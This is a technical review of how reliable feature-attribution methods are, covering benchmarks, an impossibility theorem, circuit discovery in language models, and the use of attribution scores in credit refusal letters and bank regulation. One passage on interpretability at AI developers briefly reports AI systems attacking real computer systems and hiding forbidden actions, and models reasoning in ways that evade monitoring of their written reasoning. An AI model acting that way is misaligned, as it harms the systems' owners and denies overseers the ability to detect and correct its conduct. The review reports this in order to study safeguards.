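Clark and colleagues tested one kind of network per study and used each method's default settings. They did not test SmoothGrad or the plain gradient, neither of which multiplies by the input, so the reversal may not apply to them. SmoothGrad's false alarms on the hospital tag are more direct evidence about that method.

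### Synthetic benchmarks from 2026

Attribution does better on some simpler problems. *AGOP-IxG* trains networks on three artificial tasks with 20 features, of which only five or six affect the label. It also proposes a method that multiplies the gradient by a matrix of typical training gradients to filter out unusual directions. The table shows the share of attribution that each method gave to the irrelevant features.

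| Method | Linear task | Nonlinear task | Interaction task |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 17% | 62% | 63% |
| SHAP | 16% | 41% | 50% |
| Integrated Gradients | 25% | 45% | 53% |
| AGOP-IxG | 7% | 24% | 40% |
| Equal score for every feature | 75% | 75% | 70% |

On the linear task, LIME's five highest-scoring features included 4.6 of the five relevant ones on average. On the interaction task, LIME was barely better than giving every feature the same score.

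The benchmark also reports rank correlations with the true scores, which are better results than the raw numbers suggest. On the linear task, 15 features have a true score of exactly 0. A method that gives them tiny unequal scores cannot exceed a correlation of 0.76, even if it ranks the other features perfectly. LIME's 0.70 is close to that limit. The limit is probably lower on the nonlinear task, where each class depends on only two or three features, so SHAP's 0.51 there may be a good result.

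These answers are ground truth about the data. The networks fitted their training labels perfectly, including random errors, and could have done so by using irrelevant features. Some of the attribution to those features may therefore be faithful to the network. The benchmark leaves out misclassified cases for a similar reason, but a network can also use an irrelevant feature when its answer is correct. The AGOP filter could smooth away a network's peculiarities and so score better on this benchmark while describing the network less accurately. Changing only the irrelevant features and rerunning the network would show whether the network uses them.

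Miró-Nicolau and colleagues take their answers from the model instead. They start from FunnyBirds, a set of computer-generated birds with parts such as wings and a beak. The true importance of a part is

g = f(x) − f(x without the part)

They convert the birds to silhouettes and to time series that trace the outline, and add a table with three numerical features. Across these tasks, they find significant limitations in nine widely used attribution methods.

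Their definition of importance is itself a specification choice. If a network can recognize a bird by its wings or its tail alone, removing just one of them doesn't change the output, so both get an importance of 0. For the tabular data, they lower a feature by one step out of 100. In a classifier with a sharp cut-off, this changes the output only near the cut-off, so the resulting scores resemble a plain gradient. A method that compares the input with a distant baseline may disagree with these scores because it measures something different.

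Removing features can also change how a network behaves. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) gives the example of a brain scan that a classifier correctly labels as showing a tumor. Blacking out irrelevant regions changes the prediction to "healthy", although the tumor is still visible. FunnyBirds avoids this problem by including birds with missing parts in the training data.

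Sridhar and colleagues instead correct the outputs of an existing model. They replace its class scores z with Wz + b, choosing W and b so that predictions on masked inputs match those on complete ones. This improved the sufficiency of LIME and SHAP explanations on the brain scans. But the explanations describe the corrected model, so an auditor of the original would have to show that the correction does not hide a real dependence.

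### What the impossibility theorem covers

A benchmark tests only the models its designers built, while a theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues covers a whole class of models. It concerns an auditor who uses only a feature's attribution to tell apart two behaviors near an input, such as an output that rises with the feature and one that falls. In the worst case, no complete and linear attribution method lets the auditor do better than random guessing. The theorem requires that the baseline lie at least partly outside the neighborhood of the input, and that the class of models be rich enough to include certain piecewise linear functions.

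For example, if a model f has a single feature, with input x = 1 and baseline 0, completeness requires that feature's attribution to be f(1) − f(0), whatever values f takes between 0 and 1.

| Model | Attribution | Change in output from x = 1 to x = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | +0.1 |
| 2x up to 0.5, then 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3x up to 0.5, then 2 − x | 1 | −0.1 |
| 5 − 9x up to 0.5, then x | −4 | +0.1 |

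The first three models have the same attribution, but each responds differently to an increase in x. The first and last models behave identically near the input, but their attributions have opposite signs.

Suppose an auditor's rule outputs "falling" with probability h when the attribution is 1. It correctly flags the third model with probability h and correctly clears the first with probability 1 − h. These probabilities add up to 1, so no rule can beat a coin toss on both models. Linearity extends the argument to models with many features.

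The theorem does not apply to the plain gradient, SmoothGrad or LIME, because these methods are not complete. The plain gradients in the table, 1, 0, −1 and 1, are right for all four models. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient can always detect whether the output is sensitive to small enough changes in a feature. But methods outside the theorem can still be wrong about larger changes. With σ = 1, SmoothGrad gives the third model a positive score of about 0.2, because the noise reaches inputs where the function rises.

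The theorem also doesn't cover some questions, such as how much the output differs between the baseline and the input, which the attribution in the one-feature example answers exactly. If the auditor knows that the model is linear, dividing the score by the feature's distance from the baseline gives the model's slope for that feature. Knowing only that the model is simple is not enough. For functions of the form axⁿ − x with a random coefficient a, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the attribution at x = 1 has a different sign from the slope more than a quarter of the time, for a range of baselines.

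*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that when features are correlated, separate scores for individual features cannot describe even some very simple functions, but scores for groups of features can. Grouping does not avoid the problem in the table, because there is only one feature. An auditor who wants to know what happens when x rises from 1 to 1.1 has to look at the model near x = 1, and running it at both values is enough.

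## Attribution inside language models

Comparing a model's outputs at two inputs shows whether a feature matters, but not which parts of the model are responsible. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who study how networks compute their outputs, apply similar comparisons to a network's internal components. An auditor might use the results to claim that a particular set of components makes a language model recall a fact or refuse a request.

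### From activation patching to a circuit

Most language models are transformers, which process text in layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between words, and an MLP, which transforms the information at each word separately. Every component adds its output to a running total that later components take as input. Researchers call a connection from one component to a later one an edge.

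Suppose the prompt is "Anna and Tom came in, and Tom gave the keys to". A good model continues with "Anna". Activation patching measures how much one edge contributes to this answer:

1. Run the model on the prompt and record how far the score for "Anna" exceeds the score for "Tom", say by 4.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, such as one in which Anna gives the keys, and store the value that the edge carries.
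3. Run the original prompt again, but give that edge its stored value.
4. Compare the two leads. If "Anna" is now ahead by only 1.5, the edge's score is 1.5 − 4 = −2.5.

In symbols,

S(e) = Y(x, Mₑ(x′)) − Y(x, Mₑ(x))

where x is the original prompt, x′ the corrupted one, Mₑ the value that edge e carries, and Y the lead. The corrupted prompt serves as the baseline, and for a fixed pair of prompts the score has no sampling error.

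Exact patching takes a lot of computation. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) gives a figure of two model runs per edge for each prompt. GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, has 32,491 edges, so 100 prompts would take 6.5 million runs. Those runs would test each edge only on its own. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) points out that components need not combine additively, and that a complete account of n components would take 2ⁿ runs.

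Edge attribution patching, or EAP, replaces the third step with a gradient:

S(e) ≈ (Mₑ(x′) − Mₑ(x)) · ∂Y/∂Mₑ

One backward pass gives the gradients for every edge. The approximation fails in the same cases as the plain gradient. In the lender's model, suppose we treat collateral as an internal value and patch it from 3 to 0 for an applicant with income 1. The true effect is −10 points, but the gradient at the starting point is 0, so EAP estimates the effect as −3 × 0 = 0. A variant called EAP-IG averages the gradient over several points between the original and the corrupted prompt, much as Integrated Gradients does.

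A circuit is a small set of components said to produce a behavior. To build one from attribution scores, researchers average each edge's score over many prompts and keep the highest-scoring edges, usually requiring that they connect. They then run the model with only those edges intact. The circuit error is the share of prompts on which this reduced model gives a different answer from the full one.

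### One hundred resampled datasets

Méloux and colleagues tested how much circuits change on three standard tasks. In indirect object identification, the model has to name the person who receives something. In subject-verb agreement, it has to choose a singular or plural verb, and in Greater-Than, it has to complete a year so that it is later than one in the prompt. The models were GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and a version of that Llama model trained to follow instructions.

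Exact patching scores were computed first, for GPT-2 small only. An edge's exact score varied across prompts, with a standard deviation often close to half its mean. For scores from edge attribution patching (EAP), the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

An average over prompts can be reliable despite that variation. With 100 prompts, the standard error would be 5% of the mean for exact scores and 10% or more for EAP. But errors of this size can change which edges make the cut-off for the circuit. Suppose two edges have true averages of 1.00 and 0.95, and only one can be included in the circuit. If their errors are independent, the wrong edge is chosen about 23% of the time with exact scores and at least 36% of the time with EAP, even if EAP is right on average.

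To measure the effect on whole circuits, Méloux and colleagues resampled each dataset 100 times with replacement and repeated the entire EAP-IG procedure. They also tested new datasets from the same source, and then paraphrased prompts. The table gives the average Jaccard overlap between the edges of two circuits and, for the resampled and new datasets, the circuit error.

| Task and model | Overlap, bootstrap | Overlap, new datasets | Overlap, paraphrase | Error, bootstrap | Error, new datasets |
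|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-Than, Llama | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 21% | 24% |
| Greater-Than, Llama Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 | 21% | 18% |
| Indirect object, Llama | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 66% | 15% |
| Indirect object, Llama Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 69% | 22% |
| Indirect object, GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 11% | 3% |
| Agreement, Llama | 0.66 | 0.80 | — | 80% | 77% |
| Agreement, Llama Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | — | 75% | 74% |
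| Agreement, GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | — | 8% | 6% |
| Average | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 44% | 30% |

The averages for bootstrap and paraphrase cover different rows, because Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase the very simple agreement prompts. On the five rows that have both, the overlap averages 0.43 under bootstrap and 0.80 under paraphrase.

They conclude that the general mechanism is more stable under changes of wording than under sampling noise. But a new dataset contains sampling noise too, and a bootstrap sample imitates a new dataset of the same size, so the two tests should produce similar overlaps. The errors suggest that something else changed between the tests. For Llama on indirect objects, the circuits gave a different answer from the full model on 66% of prompts under bootstrap, but on only 15% with new datasets. Perhaps the datasets or the circuits differed in size. Until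 someone explains the gap, 0.56 is a doubtful estimate of how much circuits vary from sampling alone.

Méloux and colleagues tentatively propose that researchers call a circuit stable only if its average overlap exceeds 0.8 across at least 100 bootstrap samples, though they stress that the field still has to discuss the threshold. Only one row of their results passes, agreement in GPT-2 small. For that row, the paper reports a distance of 0 between the output probabilities of the circuit and the full model, which is hard to reconcile with the two disagreeing on 8% of prompts.

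A fixed threshold is also harder to meet for small circuits. If two circuits of 25 edges differ in one edge, their overlap is 24/26 = 0.92. For two circuits of seven edges, it is 6/8 = 0.75, which does not meet the threshold. On indirect objects, the circuits for Llama Instruct had between three and twelve edges, depending on the settings.

High overlap doesn't make a circuit faithful either. The agreement circuits in the two Llama models were the most stable outside GPT-2 small, yet they gave a different answer from the full model on at least three quarters of prompts.

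### Settings, and variation that may be real

The choice of settings could matter even more than the sample. For the Greater-Than task in Llama Instruct, one version of the procedure summed the scores over prompts and patched in average activations. Another took the median score and patched in activations from corrupted prompts. The first version produced a circuit with 28 edges and the second produced one with 10, and the circuits shared only three edges. Their errors in reproducing the model's behavior were 19% and 20%, too close for an auditor to choose between them on that basis.

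In another test, Méloux and colleagues corrupted the prompt by adding Gaussian noise to the numbers that represent its words, with amplitudes from 0.01 to 5. In GPT-2 small, the overlap between circuits was most erratic at an amplitude of about 0.2. The analyst chooses the amplitude when setting up the method, as with SmoothGrad's σ.

The overlaps are still far above chance. Two random 25-edge circuits in GPT-2 small would share at least one edge about 2% of the time. When Méloux and colleagues varied many settings at once for the Greater-Than task, the 330 circuits they found together used only 464 of the 32,491 edges, and four edges appeared in more than 80% of the circuits. This is decent evidence about which few edges matter most in this task, but weak evidence for any complete circuit.

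Some of the variation between prompts may also be real, because a language model could use different edges for different prompts, just as different inputs limit different applicants' scores in the lender's model. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge this and call for work that separates true changes in the mechanism from estimation noise. Exact patching scores contain no estimation noise, so their variation must reflect real differences between pairs of prompts, including differences in how the researchers corrupted the prompts. If the model uses different mechanisms for different prompts, an auditor who averages over those prompts could get a circuit that describes none of the mechanisms well.

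Méloux and colleagues list other limits of their study. They tested only EAP and its variants, on three tasks with simple rules. The overlap measure counts every edge equally, so changes among minor edges could hide a stable core. Unstable circuits also do not prove that several circuits explain the model equally well, since finite samples could cause the same instability.

Better estimators may help with part of the problem. Arora and colleagues use training to rank a model's components by importance. At each step, their method picks a random number k, keeps roughly the k highest-scoring components intact, patches the rest, and adjusts the scores to preserve the model's answer. It leads the circuit track of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark with a score of 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up. That benchmark measures how well circuits of different sizes preserve the model's behavior,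 so a high score doesn't show that resampled prompts would give the same circuit.

### Total indices for components

Guo, Du and Chen (2026), in *Beyond Importance*, brought more of sensitivity analysis into language models in June. Their Interchange-Group Sobol Decomposition divides GPT-2 small into 24 groups, the attention heads and the MLP of each of its 12 layers. It changes one group's output at the last word of the prompt in two ways:

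- **Swap:** replace the output with the same group's output on another prompt. The method picks this donor from the ten prompts most similar in the model's confidence and in how much each layer contributes.
- **Deletion:** replace the output with zeros.

The swap index has the same form as Jansen's estimator of the total index:

ST_swap = E[(Y − Y_swap)²] / (2 Var(Y))

Y is the score of the correct answer minus the score of a wrong one. The deletion index uses Y_zero instead of Y_swap. If the swap index is larger, wrong information from the group does more damage than no information. Guo and colleagues take this as a sign that the group carries content the task needs.

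Replacing the first layer's MLP output on the prompt "Yahoo! Tech is owned by" with its output on "Cologne Carnival can be found in" moved the correct answer, "Yahoo", from first place to 95th. Across 500 pairs of prompts about facts, this MLP had the highest swap index of the 24 groups. Deletion ranked it 9th, a method that reads off each component's direct contribution to the answer ranked it 11th, and AtP*, a gradient approximation of patching, ranked it 13th.

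The other rankings were not necessarily wrong. The published difference and ratio imply a swap index of about 0.18 and a deletion index of about 0.08, but the two indices measure different things. Another test by Guo and colleagues gives some further support to the swap ranking. When they kept only the two highest-ranked groups and set the other 22 to zero, the model got 70.0% of answers right with the swap ranking and 57.4% with the deletion ranking, a gap of 12.6 points (95% interval 6.6 to 18.6).

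Using donor prompts that share either the subject or the relation shows what kind of content a group carries. The swap index of the early MLP was 0.214 when the donor had a different subject and a different relation, such as "is owned by". The index fell to 0.081 when the donor had the same relation, but only to 0.172 when it had the same subject. For the attention heads in the tenth layer, sharing the subject had the larger effect, lowering the index from 0.067 to 0.014. This suggests that the early MLP passes on the relation and the later heads pass on the subject.

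A component's role depends on the task. When the model had to identify indirect objects, deleting the early MLP did more damage than swapping it. An auditor therefore can't reuse a component's label from one behavior for another.

As in variance-based sensitivity analysis, the method measures every group on the scale of the output's variance and reports bootstrap intervals (95%, from 1,000 resamples). Each resample keeps a prompt's original, swapped and deleted outputs together, so the intervals for differences between the indices are also valid. But the method computes no first-order indices, so it cannot show how much of a group's effect comes from interactions. An auditor would need a search such as SPEX to measure that.

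It also gives up the assumption of independent inputs, since a transformer's later components depend on its earlier ones. Guo and colleagues prove that the swap index differs from an ideal total index by at most

(16Bε₁ + 3ε₂) / v₀

B is the largest possible output, v₀ is a lower limit on the output's variance, ε₁ measures how far a swap is from a fresh draw of the group's output, and ε₂ measures the dependence between groups. The bound is loose. With B = 10 and v₀ = 4, even an ε₁ of 0.01 allows an error of 0.4, more than twice the early MLP's index.

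In practice they treat an estimated total index above 1 as a warning sign and exclude the group, because a true total index cannot exceed 1. This happened for 3 of 72 combinations of group and task, all in the first layer and none in the task about facts.

The warning catches only some failures. Suppose an output is the difference between two components, each with a variance of 1, whose correlation is 0.98. Replacing one of them with an independent draw gives an index of 25, which triggers the warning. If the output is their sum, the same unrealistic replacement gives an index of 0.25, which does not trigger it. Deletion can also cause a false alarm, because it replaces the component with zeros, which are not a draw from the component's distribution. If the output's variance is 1, deleting a component that adds 10 to every output gives an index of 50, although nothing went wrong.

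Across three random seeds, Guo and colleagues found the same three leading groups for facts. In a second model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, the leading group was the first layer's attention heads instead of its MLP. All the tasks had single-word answers.

### Models reached only through an interface

Many auditors can send prompts to a language model but cannot see inside it, so they can neither patch components nor compute gradients. The model may also give different answers to the same prompt, which means that comparing one answer before a change with one answer after it proves little. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, compare whole distributions of answers instead. A token is a word or a piece of text such as a punctuation mark. For each token, the method works like this:

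1. Sample 40 answers to the original prompt.
2. Replace the token with a near-synonym and sample 40 more.
3. Convert every answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that is similar for answers with similar meanings.
4. Compute the energy distance, 2A − B − C. A is the average distance between answers to the two prompts, and B and C are the average distances among answers to the same prompt.
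5. Shuffle the 80 answers between the two groups 500 times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give at least as large an energy distance.
6. Repeat with other near-synonyms, then average the distances and the p-values.

A prompt with 60 different tokens and three synonyms for each takes about 7,200 answers.

The test in step 5 is sound and needs no assumptions about how the model works, but averaging the p-values is a mistake. If a token has no effect and its three p-values are independent, their average falls below 0.05 only about 0.06% of the time, instead of the intended 5%, so the averaged test misses many real effects. For example, if one synonym gives a p-value of 0.001 and the other two give 0.5 and 0.6, the average is 0.37, and the test misses the one change that mattered.

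This weakens one of the two main examples in Rauba and colleagues' paper, a prompt about a patient with heart failure. They found that none of the five highest-scoring words had a significant effect and took this as confirmation that the model was stable. But the test is so conservative that a lack of significance is weak evidence of stability. An auditor should report each replacement separately and correct for the number of tests.

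The heat maps have the opposite problem, because some tokens will look dark even if none of them matters. The maps show scores relative to one another, and step 4 gives even a token with no effect a positive score. The score is positive because B and C include the zero distance between each answer and itself. With 40 answers per prompt, the expected score for such a token is a twentieth of the typical distance between two answers.

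Rauba and colleagues had no ground truth for their examples, but they did compare the token rankings for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found a correlation of only 0.14. They interpret such disagreement as a difference between models. To support that interpretation, they would also need the correlation between two separate analyses of the same model, which would show how much of the disagreement is sampling error.

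Replacing a word with a near-synonym, such as "male" with "man" in a patient's record, tests only sensitivity to wording. An auditor who suspects discrimination should replace "male" with "female" and can compare the distributions in the same way.

Auditors who can run a model themselves can often avoid sampling answers. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, use the probabilities that a model assigns to each token. Their score is the natural logarithm of the ratio between a response's probability given the full prompt and its probability when one prompt token is unknown. If those probabilities are 0.02 and 0.005, the score is ln 4 = 1.39. The score explains one response rather than the whole range of answers. Shilpika and colleagues note that these probabilities are easy to get from a locally run model, but not through a chatbot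 or a vendor's interface.

### How far developers rely on interpretability

Leading developers now use interpretability in safety work, but mostly without finding complete circuits. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that Anthropic's team has moved away from its long-term aim of fully explaining neural networks and now favors research that could help with safety within about 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). In a talk about that decision, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind named Anthropic's research on whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 could tell it was being tested as an influential example.

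Lindsey gives two reasons the need has become more urgent. First, developers often look for misbehavior by reading a model's written reasoning, but newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Second, AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what led to those decisions.

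Anthropic's more practical tools translate a model's internal activity into text. One of them, the Jacobian lens, reads out the concepts that a model represents in its middle layers. Like SmoothGrad, it averages gradients, but over many positions in texts instead of over added noise. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that some positions contribute very noisy gradients that spoil the average. Their improved version sorts the positions into clusters and learns a weight for each cluster, which in practice mostly means discarding clusters that produce poor readings. In their tests, it revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably, but an auditor would also have to examine the choice of what to discard.

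According to Lindsey, Anthropic already runs production monitors based on tools that turn a model's internal activity into text. The team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. An outside auditor, who usually has less access to the model, should not rely on their readings more than the team does.

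## Attributions in audits of credit models

US law requires lenders to give applicants their reasons for denying credit, and many lenders now find those reasons with SHAP or Integrated Gradients. Attribution scores therefore already serve as evidence for applicants who want to contest a decision and for regulators who want to know how a model works. Outside auditors of language models, by contrast, have few agreed rules to apply.

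### What a refusal letter must contain

*Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026), which the US nonprofit FinRegLab drew up with a working group of banks, summarizes the two relevant laws. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a lender to state its "principal reasons" for refusing credit. If the lender relied on a credit score, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires the lender to disclose the "key factors" that lowered the score.

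The reasons must be specific and accurately describe factors the lender considered or scored. "Your credit score was too low" is not enough. But the letter need not explain how or why a factor counted, and regulators discourage listing more than four or five reasons because a longer list may overwhelm applicants. If a factor such as a recent bankruptcy leads to automatic refusal under the lender's policy, the letter must include it.

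Neither law specifies a method for finding the principal reasons or sets a limit on error. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said in 2022 that lenders must validate the tools they use to explain complex models, but it did not say how or what accuracy is required.

In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on a related duty in the *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* case. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that EU data protection law entitles such a person to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Handing over a complex formula does not satisfy this duty. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the authority or court, which weighs the two sides' interests.

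The court also suggested that it could be enough to tell people how much the result would have changed if their personal data had been different. A lender can find this out by changing the data and rerunning the model, but can't work it out from a SHAP score.

Bauer, Franke and colleagues (2026) argue in *Institutionalizing Explainability in Credit Scoring* that current rules don't specify what counts as a sufficient explanation or how anyone could verify it. They worry that explanations are unstable, and that a lender able to choose among several plausible ones may pick one that puts the responsibility on the borrower or hides a proxy for a protected attribute. The rules allow this, but the paper presents no data on how often it happens.

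### What bank supervisors expect

On April 17, 2026, three US bank regulators replaced SR 11-7, their 2011 guidance on model risk. The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It covers ordinary machine-learning credit models but excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance is not enforceable. Regulators will not criticize a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law.

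The guidance barely covers explanation. A bank has to judge whether a model's design is sound, and for some models it may find "interpretability measures" or a comparison with other models more practical than examining the theory. The guidance does not specify which measures to use or how stable or faithful they should be, and it does not mention sensitivity analysis.

The 2011 text was closer to what sensitivity analysts do. In its version, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2011) told banks to use sensitivity analysis where appropriate when building and validating models. It recommended varying several inputs at once to reveal unexpected interactions, and repeating the analysis periodically. It also suggested reporting a range instead of a single estimate to avoid "spurious precision". This advice concerned model outputs, but an auditor could apply all of it to attribution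 scores. Banks can still follow it, but they can no longer cite a supervisor who recommends it.

In *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin announcing the change, the OCC also withdrew a 1997 guide to examining credit-scoring models and promised to request information about banks' use of AI. A later OCC framework for its examiners (2026) covers banks' use of AI, which the OCC calls "Super Intelligence", in credit decisions and other activities. It includes sections on testing, documentation and auditability.

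### Testing explanation tools without ground truth

The most relevant test of these tools is FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023), a study with Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess of Stanford. The researchers built four models for credit card applications, ranging from a logistic regression with just over 40 features to a neural network with several hundred. They used tools from seven vendors and several open-source tools to explain refusals, check for unfair disparities between groups, and manage model risk.

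Nobody knew the correct explanations for the complex models, so the researchers tested three qualities they could observe. Fidelity is whether a tool finds features that matter to the prediction. Consistency is whether different tools identify the same features for the same model. Usability is whether the information helps someone do a task, such as improving their chances of approval. The researchers gave fidelity priority over consistency because agreement between tools is of little use if the tools are wrong.

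To test the fidelity of explanations for credit refusals, the researchers changed the features that each tool had picked and measured how far the model's prediction moved. They compared this with the effect of changing random features and features closely correlated with the picked ones. The features picked by the best tools had the largest effect. Changing those picked by the worst tools sometimes moved the prediction in an unexpected direction and had less effect than changing other features.

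Beating random features is easy in a model with several hundred features, because most of them probably have little effect on any one applicant. The comparison with correlated features is more demanding. If the model's prediction moves when delinquencies in the last 30 days change, but not when those in the last 90 days do, the tool has found the feature that this model uses.

The best tools did well on both simple and complex models, and the gap between good and bad tools was wider on the complex ones. No tool was best at every task. Many SHAP-based tools did well but some did not, and FinRegLab attributes this to differences in software and sampling. An auditor therefore learns little from a lender's statement that it "uses SHAP".

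The tools with high fidelity also agreed with each other more, though not completely. Their agreement on complex models improved substantially when the researchers grouped related features, such as 30-, 60- and 90-day delinquencies. Part of any such improvement is due to chance, because grouping leaves fewer items to choose from. Two tools that each picked four of 300 features at random would share 0.05 features on average, while two that picked four of 20 groups would share 0.8 groups. A fair test of grouping would subtract this chance agreement.

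Explanations were less useful for making models fairer. Lenders have traditionally identified the features that contribute most to a disparity, then removed or adjusted them. In the study, this lowered accuracy and hardly improved fairness. Automated searches that generated many alternative models reduced disparities much more, with smaller losses of accuracy. So even a correct attribution may not show a lender how best to fix its model.

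### From attribution scores to four reasons

A lender has to make several choices to turn attribution scores into a refusal letter. According to FinRegLab, banks often use a version of SHAP designed for decision trees, and Integrated Gradients for neural networks. Some early users instead fitted a simple linear model to the complex model's outputs and explained the linear model. The framework advises against this for refusal letters because such explanations are not accurate enough.

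**The comparison group.** US guidance lets a lender compare the applicant with people who scored at or just above the pass mark, or with the average applicant. It also permits similar methods, and some lenders measure how far the applicant fell below the maximum. Suppose an applicant has these points:

| Factor | Applicant | Average just above the pass mark | Average of all applicants | Maximum |
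|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 30 | 40 | 36 | 60 |
| Credit utilization | 20 | 28 | 30 | 35 |
| Length of credit history | 10 | 16 | 15 | 50 |

The main reason for refusal is payment history if the applicant is compared with people just above the pass mark, utilization if the comparison is with all applicants, and length of credit history if it is with the maximum. All three answers are arithmetically correct. Comparing with the maximum keeps the reasons the same when the lender moves its pass mark, but it makes factors on which almost everyone falls short more likely to be given as reasons. Many banks use approved applicants as the comparison group for SHAP.

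**Grouping.** One worked example in the framework concerns a refused applicant with these SHAP scores:

| Feature | SHAP score |
|---|---|
| Bank card delinquencies, last 30 days | 0.20 |
| Retail card delinquencies, last 30 days | 0.20 |
| Bank card delinquencies, last 90 days | 0.15 |
| Retail card delinquencies, last 90 days | 0.15 |
| Credit utilization today | 0.10 |
| Average utilization, last 6 months | 0.10 |
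| Total unsecured credit | 0.10 |
| Bankruptcies, last 5 years | 0.10 |

Without grouping, all four reasons in the letter would be about late card payments. If the lender adds up the SHAP scores of related features, the letter instead lists delinquencies (0.7), utilization (0.2), unsecured balances (0.1) and bankruptcies (0.1), which is more informative. Adding the scores is valid because SHAP scores are meant to be summed.

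But the result depends on how the lender groups features. If it treats bank cards and retail cards as separate reasons, each scores 0.35 and utilization comes third. Unsecured balances and bankruptcies then tie for fourth place, and a letter limited to four reasons can include only one of them. Grouping can also hide a reason. If one feature in a group adds 0.30 to the applicant's risk and another subtracts 0.25, the group's total is only 0.05. An auditor should ask for the scores before and after grouping, and for evidence that the lender fixed its groups before seeing the scores.

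An attribution score for "credit utilization" does not show whether the applicant used too much credit or too little. Models often learn that risk is lowest in the middle of the range, so "utilization too high" would be false for some applicants. Lenders can prevent this by forcing the model's output to move in only one direction as a feature rises, although that may make the model less accurate. They can also write separate reasons for each end of the range. The law does not require lenders to state a direction, but if a letter to the applicant gives one, it must be correct.

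A reason may also be a combination of factors. FinRegLab gives the example of a model that treats late mortgage payments as much riskier when the balance is $200,000 than when it is $50,000. Regulators have not settled whether a letter must mention such an interaction. Mentioning it might lead applicants to pay down their mortgage at the expense of other debts.

### A test for each reason

In its 2026 framework, FinRegLab adapts the earlier fidelity test to grouped reasons. For every refused applicant and every reason in the letter, the lender does the following:

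1. Pick a random applicant from among the best ones.
2. Copy that person's values for all the features behind the reason into the refused applicant's record.
3. Run the model again. The score should improve and the reason should fall in the ranking.
4. Repeat with other strong applicants, and report the average improvement with a confidence interval.
5. Do the same for reasons that the letter left out. These should improve the score less.

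In the worked example, copying a record without delinquencies sets those four SHAP scores to 0. Utilization then becomes the main reason at 0.23, followed by unsecured balances at 0.12 and bankruptcies at 0.11.

The change in the model's score is much stronger evidence about the model than the reason's fall in the ranking, because the same explainer produces both rankings. SHAP scores shrink whenever an applicant's values approach those of the comparison group, so the reason would probably drop out even if the original ranking had been wrong.

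The test can also reject correct reasons when features interact. Suppose an applicant to the lender from earlier sections has income of 0.5, collateral of 0.5 and two years at the address, and scores 13. A strong applicant with income of 2, collateral of 2 and the same two years scores 28. With the strong applicant as the reference, SHAP divides the 15-point gap equally between income and collateral. But copying either value alone from the strong applicant leaves the score at 13, because the other still limits it, so both reasons fail the test. Copying both raises the score to 28, so an auditor should test pairs of reasons before rejecting either one.

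FinRegLab argues that copying values from a real person helps preserve relationships between features, but this holds only for features within the same group. Suppose total debt and the debt-to-income ratio belong to one reason and income belongs to another. If the strong applicant has $10,000 of debt and a ratio of 0.1, copying both into the record of someone who earns $40,000 creates an impossible record, because the ratio should be 0.25. The confidence interval accounts for the random choice of strong applicants, but not for this problem or for the decision to draw from the best applicants instead of those who were narrowly approved.

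### One hundred retrained credit models

*SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025), a study in the journal *Risks*, measured how much feature rankings change when a lender retrains its model. It used records of 30,000 credit card accounts in Taiwan and trained 100 boosted-tree models with the same settings but different random seeds. The models performed almost equally well, each ranking a customer who defaulted as riskier than one who did not between 77.4% and 78.1% of the time.

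For each model, the study averaged every feature's absolute SHAP value over the accounts and ranked the features. It then calculated Kendall's W, which measures how well many rankings agree. A value of 1 means that all the rankings are identical, and 0 means that they have nothing in common. With m rankings, the average rank correlation between two of them is

(mW − 1) / (m − 1)

so with 100 models it is almost the same as W.

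| Features compared | Kendall's W | Average correlation between two models |
|---|---|---|
| All 79 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| The five most important | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Six with the most variable ranks | 0.34 | 0.33 |

The credit limit ranked first in 96 of the 100 models and second in the other four. At the other extreme, an indicator that a customer had used revolving credit in a particular month took 25 different ranks, from 15th to 61st.

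The study describes the six unstable features as moderately important and concludes that such features have unstable rankings. The 0.34 overstates this instability, because the study picked those six for having the most variable ranks. Rankings of randomly selected, moderately important features would probably agree better. The very high figure for all 79 features is not reassuring, because it mostly reflects how easy it is to distinguish important features from negligible ones.

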